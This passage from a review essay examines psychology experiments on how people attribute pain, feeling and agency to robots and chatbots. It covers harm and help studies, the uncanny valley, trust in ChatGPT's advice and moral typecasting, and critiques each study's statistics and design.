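The researchers conclude that people humanise a harmed robot by attributing pain to it and dehumanise it by denying it other feelings. They suggest that participants may have been justifying the harm, much as meat eaters play down the minds of animals, or correcting an automatic first reaction. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022) found a similar leftover negative effect when people saw a robot in a harmful situation, though it measured empathy and liking.

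A simpler explanation is that harm raised the pain rating and nothing else. Suppose Ana would rate the oiled George 2 for pain and 2 for everything else, while Ben, who is more generous to robots, would give it 4 and 4. The stabbing makes each of them add one point for pain, so Ana's ratings become 3 and 2 and Ben's become 5 and 4. Their other ratings, which had matched the pain rating, are now one point below it.

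In a mediation analysis of these four pairs of ratings, harm would appear to raise the other ratings by one point through pain and lower them by one point directly. Neither Ana nor Ben changed those ratings at all, because the two effects cancel out, as they very nearly did in both experiments. So the evidence that people dehumanised George is weak. The safer conclusion is that harm slightly raised perceived pain and left the rest of the mind people saw in it roughly unchanged, which is a much narrower effect than Ward and colleagues reported.

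### A third factor in the first experiment

Before comparing agency and experience, Wieringa and colleagues checked whether the ratings formed those two groups. In the first experiment, the ratings formed three groups, which the researchers called experience, agency, and "emotion understanding and morality". When they repeated the analysis with a limit of two factors, 13 capacities fell under experience and five under agency. The second experiment produced the same two groups without a limit.

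The 2007 survey put seven capacities under agency, including recognising emotions and telling right from wrong. The stories may have helped change this grouping. Some participants read that George could both detect and show emotions, and others read that it could do neither, so ratings of the two abilities would tend to rise and fall together. Pooling ratings of a robot and a beetle had a similar effect in Weisman and colleagues' studies.

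### Helping a robot

If harming a robot makes it seem more able to feel pain, helping it might make it seem more able to feel pleasure. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested this in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, with 129 people, mostly young adults, who read a story in Japanese. In the story, a relative's housework robot, HK-12, has broken down and is moving its arms aimlessly. Either the reader ("you") or the relative then repairs it or moves it to the next room.

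People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it. When the relative did the work, repairing and moving it led to almost the same ratings. Imagining the repair also made people more reluctant to throw the robot away and somewhat more willing to grant it moral rights. It didn't make them more reluctant to hit HK-12 with a bat, but nearly everyone was already very reluctant to do that. The effect on experience as a whole was weaker than the effect on pleasure and narrowly missed significance.

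The repair itself can't fully explain the higher ratings, because the relative's repair would also have fixed the robot and didn't raise them. It may still play a part, since the repaired robot presumably works again by the end of the story while the other one is still broken, and a working robot may well seem more capable of pleasure. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that helpers are more aware of their own good intentions, which makes the robot stand out as the one who benefits. Helpers may also like to think that somebody appreciated the effort. Only about 32 people read each version, so the difference between helping and watching needs to be replicated.

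The result also bears on the George experiments, where the unharmed robot got regular oiling. If reading about this kindness raised George's ratings, the comparison would understate the effect of harm. Tanibe and colleagues found no such rise when people read about someone else's kindness to HK-12. Still, Wieringa and colleagues acknowledge that a better comparison would be a version in which Richardson leaves George alone.

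### Robots that do the harm

Machines can also cause harm. In the first of three experiments in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, by Swiderska and Küster, 125 people read about an elderly man who trips near a care robot. The robot either attacks him or fails to catch him. Participants attributed less agency and consciousness to the attacking robot, though not less experience. But they rated even the attack as more accidental than intentional (2.86 out of 7). Many may have pictured a malfunctioning robot, which they would naturally rate low on control over its actions.

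The second experiment showed 112 people a picture of the scene. The robot averaged 3.39 for experience when it reached out to help, 2.67 when it raised a club and 2.42 when it did nothing. The attacker didn't score below the robot that did nothing, so the difference seems to come more from helping raising the rating than from harming lowering it. The researchers also mention that the helpful robot's face may have looked frightened, which would suggest feeling. The helpful robot's agency rating did not differ significantly from the others'.

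In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man or ran to help him. Ratings of agency, experience and consciousness were lower after the kick than after the help, by about as much for the human as for the robot. The difference in agency was large (*d* of about 0.9). People saw the kick as clearly intentional (6.30 out of 7), so a malfunction is a less likely explanation here. But there was no neutral version, so the kick may have lowered the ratings or the help may have raised them. The agency score also included understanding right from wrong, so participants may have rated the kicker low on morals while still thinking it could plan.

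The man also seemed to suffer slightly less alongside a robot than alongside a human (5.68 compared with 6.09). Swiderska and Küster speculate that harm seems less serious when a lesser mind causes it. But these averages include the animations in which the robot or human was helping, so they don't isolate the effect of harm.

### Why a wrong might need a victim

Ward and colleagues explain this by proposing that people understand a wrong as something one mind does to another. If there is an obvious wrongdoer but nobody who could suffer, people see a mind in whatever was harmed, which psychologists call dyadic completion. Accidental harm did not have the same effect in the original research, which supports the idea that people are responding to a wrong. Wieringa and colleagues also cite a study of offensive but apparently harmless acts, in which people saw more victims when they had to answer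 quickly, so dyadic completion may be automatic.

The George experiments fit this explanation less well than one might expect. On a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"), participants rated the stabbing 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and the oiling about 5.1 in both. Harm changed moral judgments by well over two points but perceived pain by less than half a point. Participants judged the stabbing about equally wrong whether or not George showed emotions. They also saw Richardson as a much less kind and helpful person when he stabbed George. They seem to have condemned him while doubting that the robot felt anything.

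Sympathy is another possible mechanism. Küster and Swiderska showed 253 people a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, and a hand holding out a taser or a flower. The burned faces seemed to have more mind and more ability to feel pain, but what the hand held made no significant difference. Participants' sympathy accounted for about as much of the burn's effect as perceived pain did. The same researchers had already studied wounded faces in *Avatars in Pain* (2018).

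Perhaps a visible injury makes people think about what the injured thing might be feeling, whoever caused it. Attention alone doesn't easily explain why accidents had less effect in the 2013 research, since an accident also draws attention to its victim. The burn may simply have suggested skin, and so a body that can feel pain. It raised perceived mind by only about 0.2 points out of 7 for the robotic faces, compared with about 0.8 for the human ones. The increase for human faces contrasts with the result for Sharon, in whom people saw less mind when she was harmed.

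When Richardson stabs George's sensors out of spite, readers may also reasonably infer that the robot can feel something. Richardson knows George well, and few people would bother to torment an object they thought had no feelings. This could explain the results for George but not those for Ann, whose nurse wanted money and had no need to believe that her patient could suffer.

Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Anyone who reads about a stabbing and then sees a question about pain can probably guess what the study is about. A demand effect doesn't easily explain why Sharon seemed less able to feel pain after her boss abused her, but it could explain the later George results, because a participant trying to be helpful might raise only the pain rating. Researchers could check by showing the materials to a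 separate group and asking what the study is meant to find.

### Reading the correlation in both directions

Researchers usually take the 2007 correlation of .85 between perceived experience and reluctance to harm as a sign that perceived feeling leads to concern, and some experiments support this. For example, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) found in *Pay Them No Mind* that changing how much mind people explicitly attributed to a robot changed how acceptable they found abusing it. The harm and help experiments suggest that part of the correlation could also arise because concern leads people to perceive feeling.

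The rater's personality can also contribute. Tanibe and colleagues measured psychopathic traits, such as callousness, before participants read about the robot HK-12. People with more of these traits thought it less capable of pleasure and granted it fewer moral rights. If a sample includes both callous and tender-hearted people, the two ratings will correlate even if neither affects the other.

The reverse effect looks too small to explain a correlation of .85. Stabbing George raised its pain rating by about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. That is 5 to 7% of the scale's length, whereas the characters in the 2007 study ranged from a dead woman to healthy adults. The effect could matter more in comparisons between machines. The 14 AI systems in Ladak and colleagues' rating study differed by only 12 points out of 100 in average experience, so a shift of 5 to 7 points,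 if it carried over to that scale, would equal about half that difference.

The order of a study's questions can also affect the answers. Asking "How wrong would it be to harm it?" prompts people to imagine the harm, which might raise their next rating of the machine's capacity for pain. This probably had little effect on the 2007 survey, because few respondents answered both questions. When the same people answer both, researchers can randomise the order and see whether the pain ratings change.

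Mediation analysis doesn't establish the direction of causation either. Tanibe and colleagues found that perceived pleasure statistically accounted for the effect of helping on moral rights. But they measured both perceived pleasure and moral rights after the story, so people may have first felt protective towards HK-12 and then attributed pleasure to it as a result.

The two directions of influence could also reinforce each other. Someone who repairs a household robot may begin to think that it enjoys working again, become reluctant to replace it, and so repair it the next time it breaks. These experiments measured people's reactions only once, after a single story, picture or animation, so they can't show whether this cycle builds up over years of looking after the same machine.

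## When a machine that seems to feel is unsettling and when it is welcome

Seeing feeling in a machine can make people protective of it, but it can also unsettle them. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, up to a point where they become unnerving. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. Researchers have attributed the dip to odd facial features, reminders of death and confusion over whether the robot is a person or an object. In their 2012 paper, Gray and Wegner proposed instead that a humanlike robot disturbs people because its appearance makes them think it can feel.

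### A face, a computer and a man

They tested this in three experiments, recruiting participants at subway stations and university dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the first, 120 people watched 12 seconds of video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, with only the wiring and components visible. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray, and in the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read about his mental capacities. All participants rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

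| What participants saw or read about | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar's face | 1.77 |
| A normal but very powerful computer | 1.22 |
| A computer that plans and has self-control | 1.36 |
| A computer that feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who can't plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| A man who can't feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

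People who saw Kaspar's face rated it more able to feel pain and fear than people who saw its back (1.71 compared with 1.30), but no more able to plan or control itself. Perceived experience, but not perceived agency, predicted unease. Of the three experiments, only this one included a mediation test, which suggested that part of the face's effect on unease came through perceived experience. That part was about 30%, by a rough calculation from the published statistics, so most of the effect had some other source.

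The comparison also has a flaw, which Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, pointed out. One group saw the robot from the front and the other from the back, so the viewpoint could have mattered as well as the humanlike face. (Wegner was one of Broadbent's co-authors.)

The supercomputer has no face, which removes that problem. The text about feelings raised perceived experience by 3.5 points, and the text about planning raised perceived agency by only 2.1. Unease rose by about 0.6 points for each point of perceived experience but by less than 0.1 for each point of perceived agency, so the larger change in beliefs can't explain the result.

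A bigger worry is that the two feelings named in the text, hunger and fear, are both unpleasant. Readers may have been disturbed by a computer that suffers, or by what a frightened computer might do. A Delta-Cray that enjoyed music might have bothered them much less. Each group also had only about 15 people, and the difference between the feeling computer and the normal one (*d* of about 4.4) is of a size rarely seen in psychology. Later studies of unease found much smaller effects.

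A similar objection applies to the man who can't feel. Gray and Wegner compare him to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a normal person but has no conscious experience. He also sounds a little like a psychopath, and people have practical reasons to be uneasy about someone who feels no pain or fear.

### The expectation account

Gray and Wegner attribute all three results to people's expectations. They argue that people regard feeling as basic to humans and absent from machines, so a computer that feels and a man who doesn't both violate those expectations. A computer that plans doesn't violate them, since people are used to machines that do things by themselves.

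One of the researchers' own results doesn't fit well with the idea that machines are unsettling when they seem to have abilities people consider foreign to computers. In a side study, 28 people rated how well words for agency and experience describe typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher on both, and the gap was about as large for agency as for experience. If people think planning is as foreign to computers as fear is, a computer that plans should have been unsettling too.

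Gray and Wegner reply that such ratings don't capture a deeper, unspoken expectation. They cite an unpublished test in which people associated "human mind" more strongly with words for feeling than with words for agency. They may be right, but they also treat the unease itself as evidence for the expectation, and an expectation inferred from unease can't do much to explain that unease.

They accept that perceived mind is only one cause of the uncanny valley, and mention that monkeys show a version of it too. In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues describe a rival, nearly opposite hypothesis, that androids are eerie because people stop attributing a mind to them. This might happen when someone mistakes an android for a person at first glance and then notices that it's a machine.

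### Telling people that robots can't feel

The basic finding has held up in online experiments that used descriptions of robots. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues found that a robot that could feel seemed eerier than one that could plan and control itself. But the planning robot also seemed eerier than a robot with no mind, so the 2012 experiments were probably too small to detect a modest effect of agency.

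Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, studied Kaspar again with many more people. Among 299 Americans who watched the video of its face, unease correlated at .32 with perceived experience and at .01 with perceived agency. The researchers then tried to remove the unease by having half of another 782 Americans read that robots can't feel love, pain or pleasure and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits" before watching a humanlike or mechanical-looking Kaspar.

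They repeated the experiment in Japan with 349 guests at the Henn na Hotel, where robots do most of the work. A research assistant greeted the guests, giving some of them a similar message, before they checked in with either a humanlike robot or one that didn't look human. The table shows the guests' unease on a scale from 1 to 7. The figures for the robots that didn't look human are calculated from the published averages.

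| Robot | No message | Told that robots can't feel |
|---|---|---|
| Video, humanlike | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| Video, mechanical | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Hotel, humanlike | 3.93 | 3.14 |
| Hotel, not humanlike | 3.03 | 3.10 |

The message reduced unease about the humanlike robots but made no significant difference to unease about the other robots. It also lowered perceived experience without changing perceived agency. This is much better evidence than the original mediation test, because the researchers changed what people believed about the robot's feelings while keeping its appearance the same.

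As Yam and colleagues admit, the message was heavy-handed, so a demand effect is possible. But guests who were simply being obliging should also have reported less unease about the other receptionist, which had plenty of room to fall from 3.03. The result is awkward for the rival hypothesis too, since denying the robot a mind made it less eerie, not more. (Its defenders could reply that people who hear beforehand that a robot is mindless never see a mind to take away.)

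Perceived feeling still explains only part of the unease. Among people who had not read the message that robots feel nothing, the humanlike Kaspar was about 1.06 points more unsettling than the mechanical one, and perceived experience accounted for 0.14 of those points, or 13%. Even people who had just read the message found the humanlike version about half a point more unsettling. In the hotel, perceived experience accounted for more of the difference, 0.40 of 0.90 points, or 44%, and the message removed nearly all of the difference between the two receptionists.

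Broadbent and colleagues' experiment found no significant correlation between how eerie a robot seemed and how much experience people perceived in it, for either of the two faces tested. A healthcare robot took 30 people's blood pressure three times, with its screen showing a humanlike face, a silver face with blank holes for eyes, or no face. People saw the most mind in the robot when it had the humanlike face, and 18 of the 30 liked that version best. They rated the silver face eerier than the humanlike one (54 out of 100, compared with 40).

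With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be significant, so Broadbent and colleagues could easily have missed one of the size Yam found. But the correlation was almost exactly zero for the silver face and slightly negative for the humanlike one (−.21). People who found the humanlike face eerier did tend to rate the robot as less sociable, kind and trustworthy (correlations of around −.5). People may mind a robot with feelings less if the feelings seem friendly.

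### Guests who forgive a robot's mistakes

Evidence from the same hotel also suggests that people can welcome a robot that seems to feel. Yam, Bigman and colleagues (2021), in *Robots at Work*, found that guests who saw the robots as more humanlike were generally more satisfied, and that perceived experience, but not perceived agency, accounted for the link. When the service went wrong, guests who saw more feeling in the robots were less put off. The researchers had also predicted that perceived agency would make failures harder to forgive, presumably because a competent robot has less excuse, but it did not. A laboratory experiment with a service robot gave the same results.

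This seems to contradict the other hotel study, in which guests' satisfaction with the check-in robot correlated at .38 with its perceived agency and at only .06 with its perceived experience. The two studies may have measured different kinds of satisfaction. Yam writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the *Robots at Work* guests rated their stay. Someone could enjoy staying among robots that seem alive and still want the one at the desk only to check them in.

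The correlation between perceived experience and satisfaction may also be only .06 because guests liked a receptionist that seemed to feel but also found it creepy, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Guests who saw more feeling in the check-in robot were more uneasy (.35), and uneasy guests were less satisfied (−.29). With unease held constant, the published correlations imply a link of about +.18 between perceived experience and satisfaction, or +.11 with perceived agency held constant as well. This link is small and correlational, but it would reconcile the two studies.

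Unease and satisfaction were only weakly correlated (−.29, or about 8% of variance shared), so many guests must have been both unsettled and satisfied, or neither. The 2012 experiments measured only unease, so they couldn't have found that people also liked the feeling computer.

### Companions

Feeling ought to be most welcome in a machine that serves as a companion. Banks and Li also asked the people who chatted with their Replika how good a companion it could be. Their October 2026 paper separates two kinds of companionship, one in which people feel that they and the machine are in step and care for each other, and one in which they feel that it inspires or improves them.

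People who had read that the companion had a mind rated it higher on the first kind of companionship than people who had read that it had none, but not on the second. Among beliefs about AI in general, measured before the chat, belief that AI can feel was associated with the first kind, and belief that it can think and plan was associated with the second. Loneliness had almost no influence on either association.

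The pattern is plausible, since it is hard to feel in step with something that has no inner life, but a clever, unfeeling program could still be inspiring. However, this was the small study in which the descriptions barely changed perceived mind. The two kinds of companionship also correlated at .78, so the division depends on the small part they don't share. Both ratings averaged below the midpoint, which suggests that most people weren't keen on the companion, whatever they thought about its mind. Banks and Li didn't ask whether the companion made anyone uneasy.

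### Taking a chatbot's advice

When people want facts, a machine that seems to feel may have no advantage. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, no better than the participants' own first answers. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and guilt.

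When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by about three percentage points for every ten points higher they rated its intelligence. Those who attributed more experience to it switched less often, though this link was weaker and only just statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased.

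Another possibility is that experience ratings partly reflect what people use AI for. Frequent users of social AI, such as Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. They may be less interested in chatbots as a source of facts. The researchers measured beliefs about ChatGPT but didn't change them, so they can't separate these explanations.

Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of .25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (−.10). A company that surveyed its users might conclude that a chatbot with apparent feelings is more persuasive, even though it isn't on factual questions. Colombatto and colleagues note that the result could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion might seem more relevant than a good memory.

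### What decides the direction

Yam argues in the SPSP article that people welcome humanlike robots that serve them but resent those that can criticise or replace them. In one experiment on this resentment, a supervisor gave people negative feedback on their work. Yam, Goh and colleagues report in *When your boss is a robot* that workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human, and that most people switched the robot off in retaliation when given the chance.

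According to Yam, people resented the humanlike robot boss because they saw more agency in it, which made the criticism seem deliberate. The forgiving hotel guests were responding to perceived experience. The two studies differ both in the robot's role and in whether perceived agency or experience mattered, so they can't show that the role reversed the effect of either one, for example by making perceived feeling welcome in a servant and unwelcome in a manager.

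What makes a robot seem threatening may also differ from what makes it unsettling. *I, Robot* found that perceived agency and perceived experience were both related to the damage people expected robots to do to humans and human identity.

Appel and colleagues tested the machine's role more directly. When they described the robot as working in a nursing environment, the ability to feel added less eeriness, though it didn't become an advantage. This fits the expectation account quite well. People expect a nurse to have feelings, so a feeling robot is less out of place at a bedside than in a computer room.

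The effect of familiarity is harder to assess. Kaspar's face scored 19% of the way up the unease scale in 2012 and 32% in the 2021 paper, among those who hadn't read the message. Different samples and a longer scale could explain the rise, but the scores don't suggest that people were getting used to humanlike robots. The hotel guests had chosen to stay with robots and still reported more unease than the people who watched the videos. However, all these data predate ChatGPT's release, and few people can have had much experience with humanlike robots by then.

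Changed expectations could matter more for chatbots. If people came to think of feeling as normal in a machine, a chatbot that seemed to feel would no longer violate their expectations. In the summer of 2024, most of the public evidently still expected a machine without feelings. Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT an average of 12 out of 100 for experience. Their average rating for consciousness was 21.5, compared with 25.6 in the 2023 survey, though the researchers suspect that this reflects a different sample. People who use chatbots more do tend to see more mind in them.

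People may have come to expect machines to display feeling. A chatbot that writes "I'm so glad you told me" is now ordinary, and users can enjoy the warmth without believing that the chatbot feels anything. The Delta-Cray description, by contrast, told readers that the computer really felt hunger and fear. Gray and Wegner predicted that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions could also be unnerving, but conveying emotions may affect people quite differently from convincing them that the emotions are real.

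Nobody seems to have repeated the Delta-Cray experiment with a current chatbot. Banks and Li's study and the advice study both used real or supposed chatbots, but neither measured unease. A good replication would give everyone the same chatbot but tell some people in writing that it feels nothing, others that it feels contentment, and others that it feels fear. It would also vary the chatbot's job, such as companion or tax adviser, and ask people how uneasy it made them and whether they wanted to keep using it. If the chatbot disturbed only the people told that it feels fear, the 2012 result would be due more to the unpleasant feelings in the description than to feeling in general.

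## Whether being seen as an agent rules out being seen as a victim

People can easily understand that a burglar's own flat has been burgled, but few would feel as sorry for him as for a neighbour who was burgled. According to Gray and Wegner's moral typecasting hypothesis, seeing someone as a wrongdoer or a hero makes people less ready to think that person can suffer, and seeing someone as a victim makes people less ready to blame them. If the same is true of machines, people will readily blame an AI system they know mainly for what it does, but will find it hard to pity.

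### From one event to a whole character

Stealing, hurting and rescuing all involve someone who acts (the moral agent) and someone on the receiving end (the moral patient). Unlike friendship, these relations run one way, so A can rob B without B robbing A. Gray and Wegner argue that people use these two roles to judge individuals as well as events. A moral agent should therefore seem less sensitive to pain and pleasure, and a moral patient should seem to deserve less blame or praise. A person standing next to a strong agent should also look more like a patient, and vice versa.

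A thief is, almost by definition, not the victim of his own theft. It doesn't follow that he will feel less pain when he stubs his toe a week later, so inferring a person's general character from his role in a single event requires evidence.

### How much pain heroes and villains seem to feel

In one study, 38 people imagined 14 individuals stepping barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet. The individuals included heroes such as Mother Teresa, villains such as Hitler, ordinary people such as a network administrator, and three vulnerable people, including an orphan. Participants chose a cartoon face to show how much pain each would feel, and rated how much blame or praise each deserved. The more extreme the blame or praise, the less pain participants expected (a correlation of −.67). The correlation was almost the same without the villains (−.64) or without the heroes (−.66). However,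 both of these analyses still included the three vulnerable people, who could account for much of the correlation.

To test for causes, Gray and Wegner described two men, Jeffrey and Michael, who differed in one detail. Participants compared them on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 meaning "Can't decide", so a rating could be at most 3 points from the midpoint.

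| What participants read | What they judged | Average shift from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey is genetically less sensitive to pain | Who is more responsible for a car they stole together | 0.41 towards Jeffrey |
| Jeffrey leads a walkout in defence of green policies | Who feels more pain from spilled coffee | 0.84 towards Michael |
| Jeffrey leads a change to polluting policies | Who feels more pain from spilled coffee | 0.36 towards Michael |
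| Jeffrey gets Michael to leave a restaurant without paying | Who feels more pain after a fall | 0.53 towards Michael |
| Jeffrey gets Michael to book certain flights | Who feels more pain after a fall | 0.09 towards Jeffrey (not significant) |

The last two rows matter most for machines. Jeffrey's actions seemed about equally intentional in both stories, but he seemed less sensitive to pain only when he was dishonest. Gray and Wegner conclude that moral agency, not agency in general, makes people seem less able to suffer. But Jeffrey may just have seemed tougher. Walking out on a boss or a restaurant bill takes more nerve than choosing a flight, and people may expect someone with nerve to be less bothered by a scraped hand. A timid wrongdoer, such as an accountant who quietly falsifies the books, would have been a better test.

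In the last study, 82 people divided imaginary pills between pairs of people. When the pills caused pain, they gave the most to the serial killer Ted Bundy, but they also gave more to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher or a radiology technician. When the pills caused pleasure, the order reversed. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama, after everything he had done, "can take the pain". The instructions reminded everyone that some people may be more sensitive than others, which encourages this kind of reasoning. Participants may also have thought that Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama would volunteer to take the pain.

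### Small effects and a partial replication

Gray and Wegner often asked for side-by-side comparisons because their pretests had shown that some effects were harder to detect otherwise. If two men are otherwise identical, a faint hunch is enough to decide the answer. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that people use moral roles to break a tie than that they find it hard to pity a wrongdoer.

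The most direct test of whether a role carries over from one situation to another found only a small effect. In the study's scenario, Jeffrey hid cocaine in Michael's desk and got him fired. Participants then judged the two men in unrelated situations, where each man short-changed a waitress and tripped and scraped his hands. They tended to judge that Jeffrey deserved more blame and felt less pain than Michael, but both average ratings were only about a quarter of a point from "Can't decide".

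One study without comparisons found much larger differences. Sixty people read about either Chris, an ordinary man, or Matthew, a man with a severe intellectual disability. Matthew was rated higher for feeling pain and pleasure (5.83 out of 7, compared with 4.28) and lower for responsibility and intention (4.25 compared with 5.54). Chris's rating for pain and pleasure was barely above the midpoint, which is odd because hardly anyone doubts that an ordinary man can feel pain. Participants may have been rating how easily each man gets hurt.

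In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) replicated one of Gray and Wegner's findings, that people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult. The effect was slightly larger than the original (*d* of 0.95, compared with 0.80). Anyone would expect that difference in responsibility even without typecasting, so it doesn't show that agents seem to feel less. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao called the original studies underpowered and planned to repeat several of them with better measures, but had no results yet.

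### The wider theory and its critics

In 2012, Gray and colleagues made typecasting part of a broader theory called dyadic morality. In this theory, people picture a wrong as one mind deliberately making another suffer, and they understand less typical wrongs in the same terms. The researchers compare this to picturing a dog with fur, a tail and a bark, though some dogs lack one of these. When about 100 people from various cultures named something morally wrong, 51% chose murder, rape or another direct harm. In another study, people who thought flag burning more immoral also rated injuries such as a stubbed toe as more painful, but they didn't find unpleasant foods any more disgusting.

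The theory also implies that people escape blame better by playing the victim than by pointing to their good deeds, because a hero is still an agent. Gray and colleagues cite experiments that found this. They also suggest that people excuse crimes of passion because they see the offender as a victim of his own rage.

The main objection is that some wrongs don't seem to have a victim. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others argue that people have separate moral concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Many people still condemn sex between adult siblings after hearing that both enjoyed it and used protection. Gray and colleagues reply that such assurances may not remove an intuitive sense of harm, just as a visitor on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon can be terrified while knowing that it is safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because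 its defenders can say that people who condemn an act but deny that it has a victim still sense one. Critics writing for SPSP suspect that the theory is too good to be true, since its defenders claim that it is simpler than its main rival, fits recent evidence better and allows more for cultural differences.

Supporters also point to a correlation of .87 between concerns about harm and impurity, which SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* presents as a sign that the two are hardly distinct. But two things can be strongly correlated and still be different, as pain and planning were in the 2007 mind survey.

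A more specific dispute is about intent. If people understand every wrong in the same way, intent should matter about equally for all of them. Some experiments suggest that it matters less for impure acts than for harmful ones, while others have found no difference. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) repeated one of the studies that had found no difference, and this time there was a small one. The earlier study's data also showed a significant difference under a statistical model better suited to rating scales. This favours the view that people have more than one moral system, though the difference is small enough that those systems could overlap considerably.

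*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that a fixed template of agent and patient conflicts with decades of research showing that people's categories shift with context. The comparison with dogs partly answers this, because it allows for exceptions. A later version of the theory, *The theory of dyadic morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017), still rejects separate moral foundations and harmless wrongs, but accepts that people hold many different values and see harm in different things.

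Typecasting doesn't depend on who wins this argument. It requires only that typical moral events have two roles, which few critics would dispute.

### Wrongdoers who seem less capable

A different challenge comes from *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016), which found in six studies that people who do harm seem to have less agency, which includes planning and self-control. If doing harm made someone a typical agent in our eyes, we might expect the opposite. In the first study, 60 Americans read about John, who either mugged people at night, gave them food and shelter, or worked in retail. The mugger seemed to have less agency than either of the others. The same was true of harmful corporations, and dislike of the wrongdoer didn't explain the effect. The researchers think people mostly infer a lack of reason or self-control from the bad behaviour itself.

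Khamitov and colleagues point out that Gray and Wegner had mostly measured intention, blame and praise, which are closer to what this report calls moral agency than to agency. A mugger can be entirely to blame and still seem bad at planning his life, so both sets of results can be right. The 2016 studies show that more blame does not always come with more perceived agency.

They suggest another reason why villains might seem to feel less. People dehumanise criminals, and participants in earlier research saw less emotional depth and warmth in those who had committed worse crimes. That would explain the ratings of Hitler without typecasting. It can't explain the ratings of Mother Teresa, so the ratings of heroes are more important evidence for the hypothesis.

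### What typecasting predicts for AI

Suppose a delivery robot knocks a cyclist off her bike. Typecasting predicts that people who see the robot as a wrongdoer will think it less able to suffer and care less if someone later kicks it. People should also care less about harm to a robot they see as a hero for pulling the cyclist out of the road. If they first read that vandals had beaten the robot, they should blame it less for the collision. A person who appears next to the guilty robot, perhaps its operator, should seem a little more like a victim.

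Judging by the story about booking flights, perceived planning shouldn't be enough to produce these effects. In Ladak and colleagues' study, the Diplomacy program Cicero scored highest of the AI systems for agency but near the bottom for moral agency, so typecasting gives no particular reason to expect people to pity it less.

Existing ratings seem to contradict the hypothesis that being seen as an agent rules out being seen as a victim. Adults scored highest for both moral agency and moral patiency, and people who saw more agency in an AI system tended to grant it slightly more moral patiency.

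### Why a positive correlation doesn't settle it

Ratings of moral agency and moral patiency could correlate positively even if people fit each party to only one role at a time. An adult can take part in many more moral events than a rock, on either side of them, so adults would score higher on both. Similarly, nobody can win and lose the same game of chess, but the club members with the most wins may also have the most losses because they play more often.

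Moral agency and moral patiency scores can also be positively correlated because some raters are more generous to machines than others and score a chatbot higher on both. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people see a chatbot as having more or less moral patiency when it does something wrong.

But this defence limits what Gray and Wegner can claim, since they used a correlation across 14 people as evidence for their hypothesis. They can reasonably say that the trade-off between roles was easier to see because their list contained only humans, who all have plenty of mind. If so, they can't also claim that typecasting governs how people rank everything from rocks to adults. Gray and colleagues write that people see moral agents as incapable of being moral patients, but the ratings of ordinary adults are enough to show that this is too strong. A moral role could still shift perceptions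 a little, during an event or for some time afterwards.

### Tests with machines

Direct tests with robots or chatbots are hard to find. Swiderska and Kuester believed their three experiments, published in 2020, were the first systematic study to present a robot as malevolent. Participants generally attributed less mind to robots that attacked or kicked an elderly man than to benevolent robots. The researchers interpret this as dehumanisation rather than typecasting.

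In their picture experiment, the answer depended heavily on how agency was measured. People rated the robot with a club as more active than the helpful one (4.87 out of 7, compared with 4.13) and its behaviour as more intentional (5.89 compared with 4.71). Their ratings of the two robots' abilities, such as planning, did not differ significantly. Someone who defines agency as activity or intention could therefore claim some support for typecasting.

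The helpful robot is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, which predicts that heroes will seem less able to feel. This robot seemed more able to feel than the robot that did nothing, although that may be because its face looked frightened.

The results of the conjoint experiment by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, described earlier, also go against typecasting. People thought it more wrong to harm AIs that acted on moral judgments, and no other feature had a larger effect. But in the pill study, people chose to hurt the saintly figures. Both studies made people choose between pairs, but the conjoint experiment asked about wrongness, while the pill study drew attention to sensitivity. People may well think both that Mother Teresa can bear the pain and that it would be especially wrong to hurt her. If so, typecasting could affect how much a good machine seems to feel without reducing moral concern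 for it.

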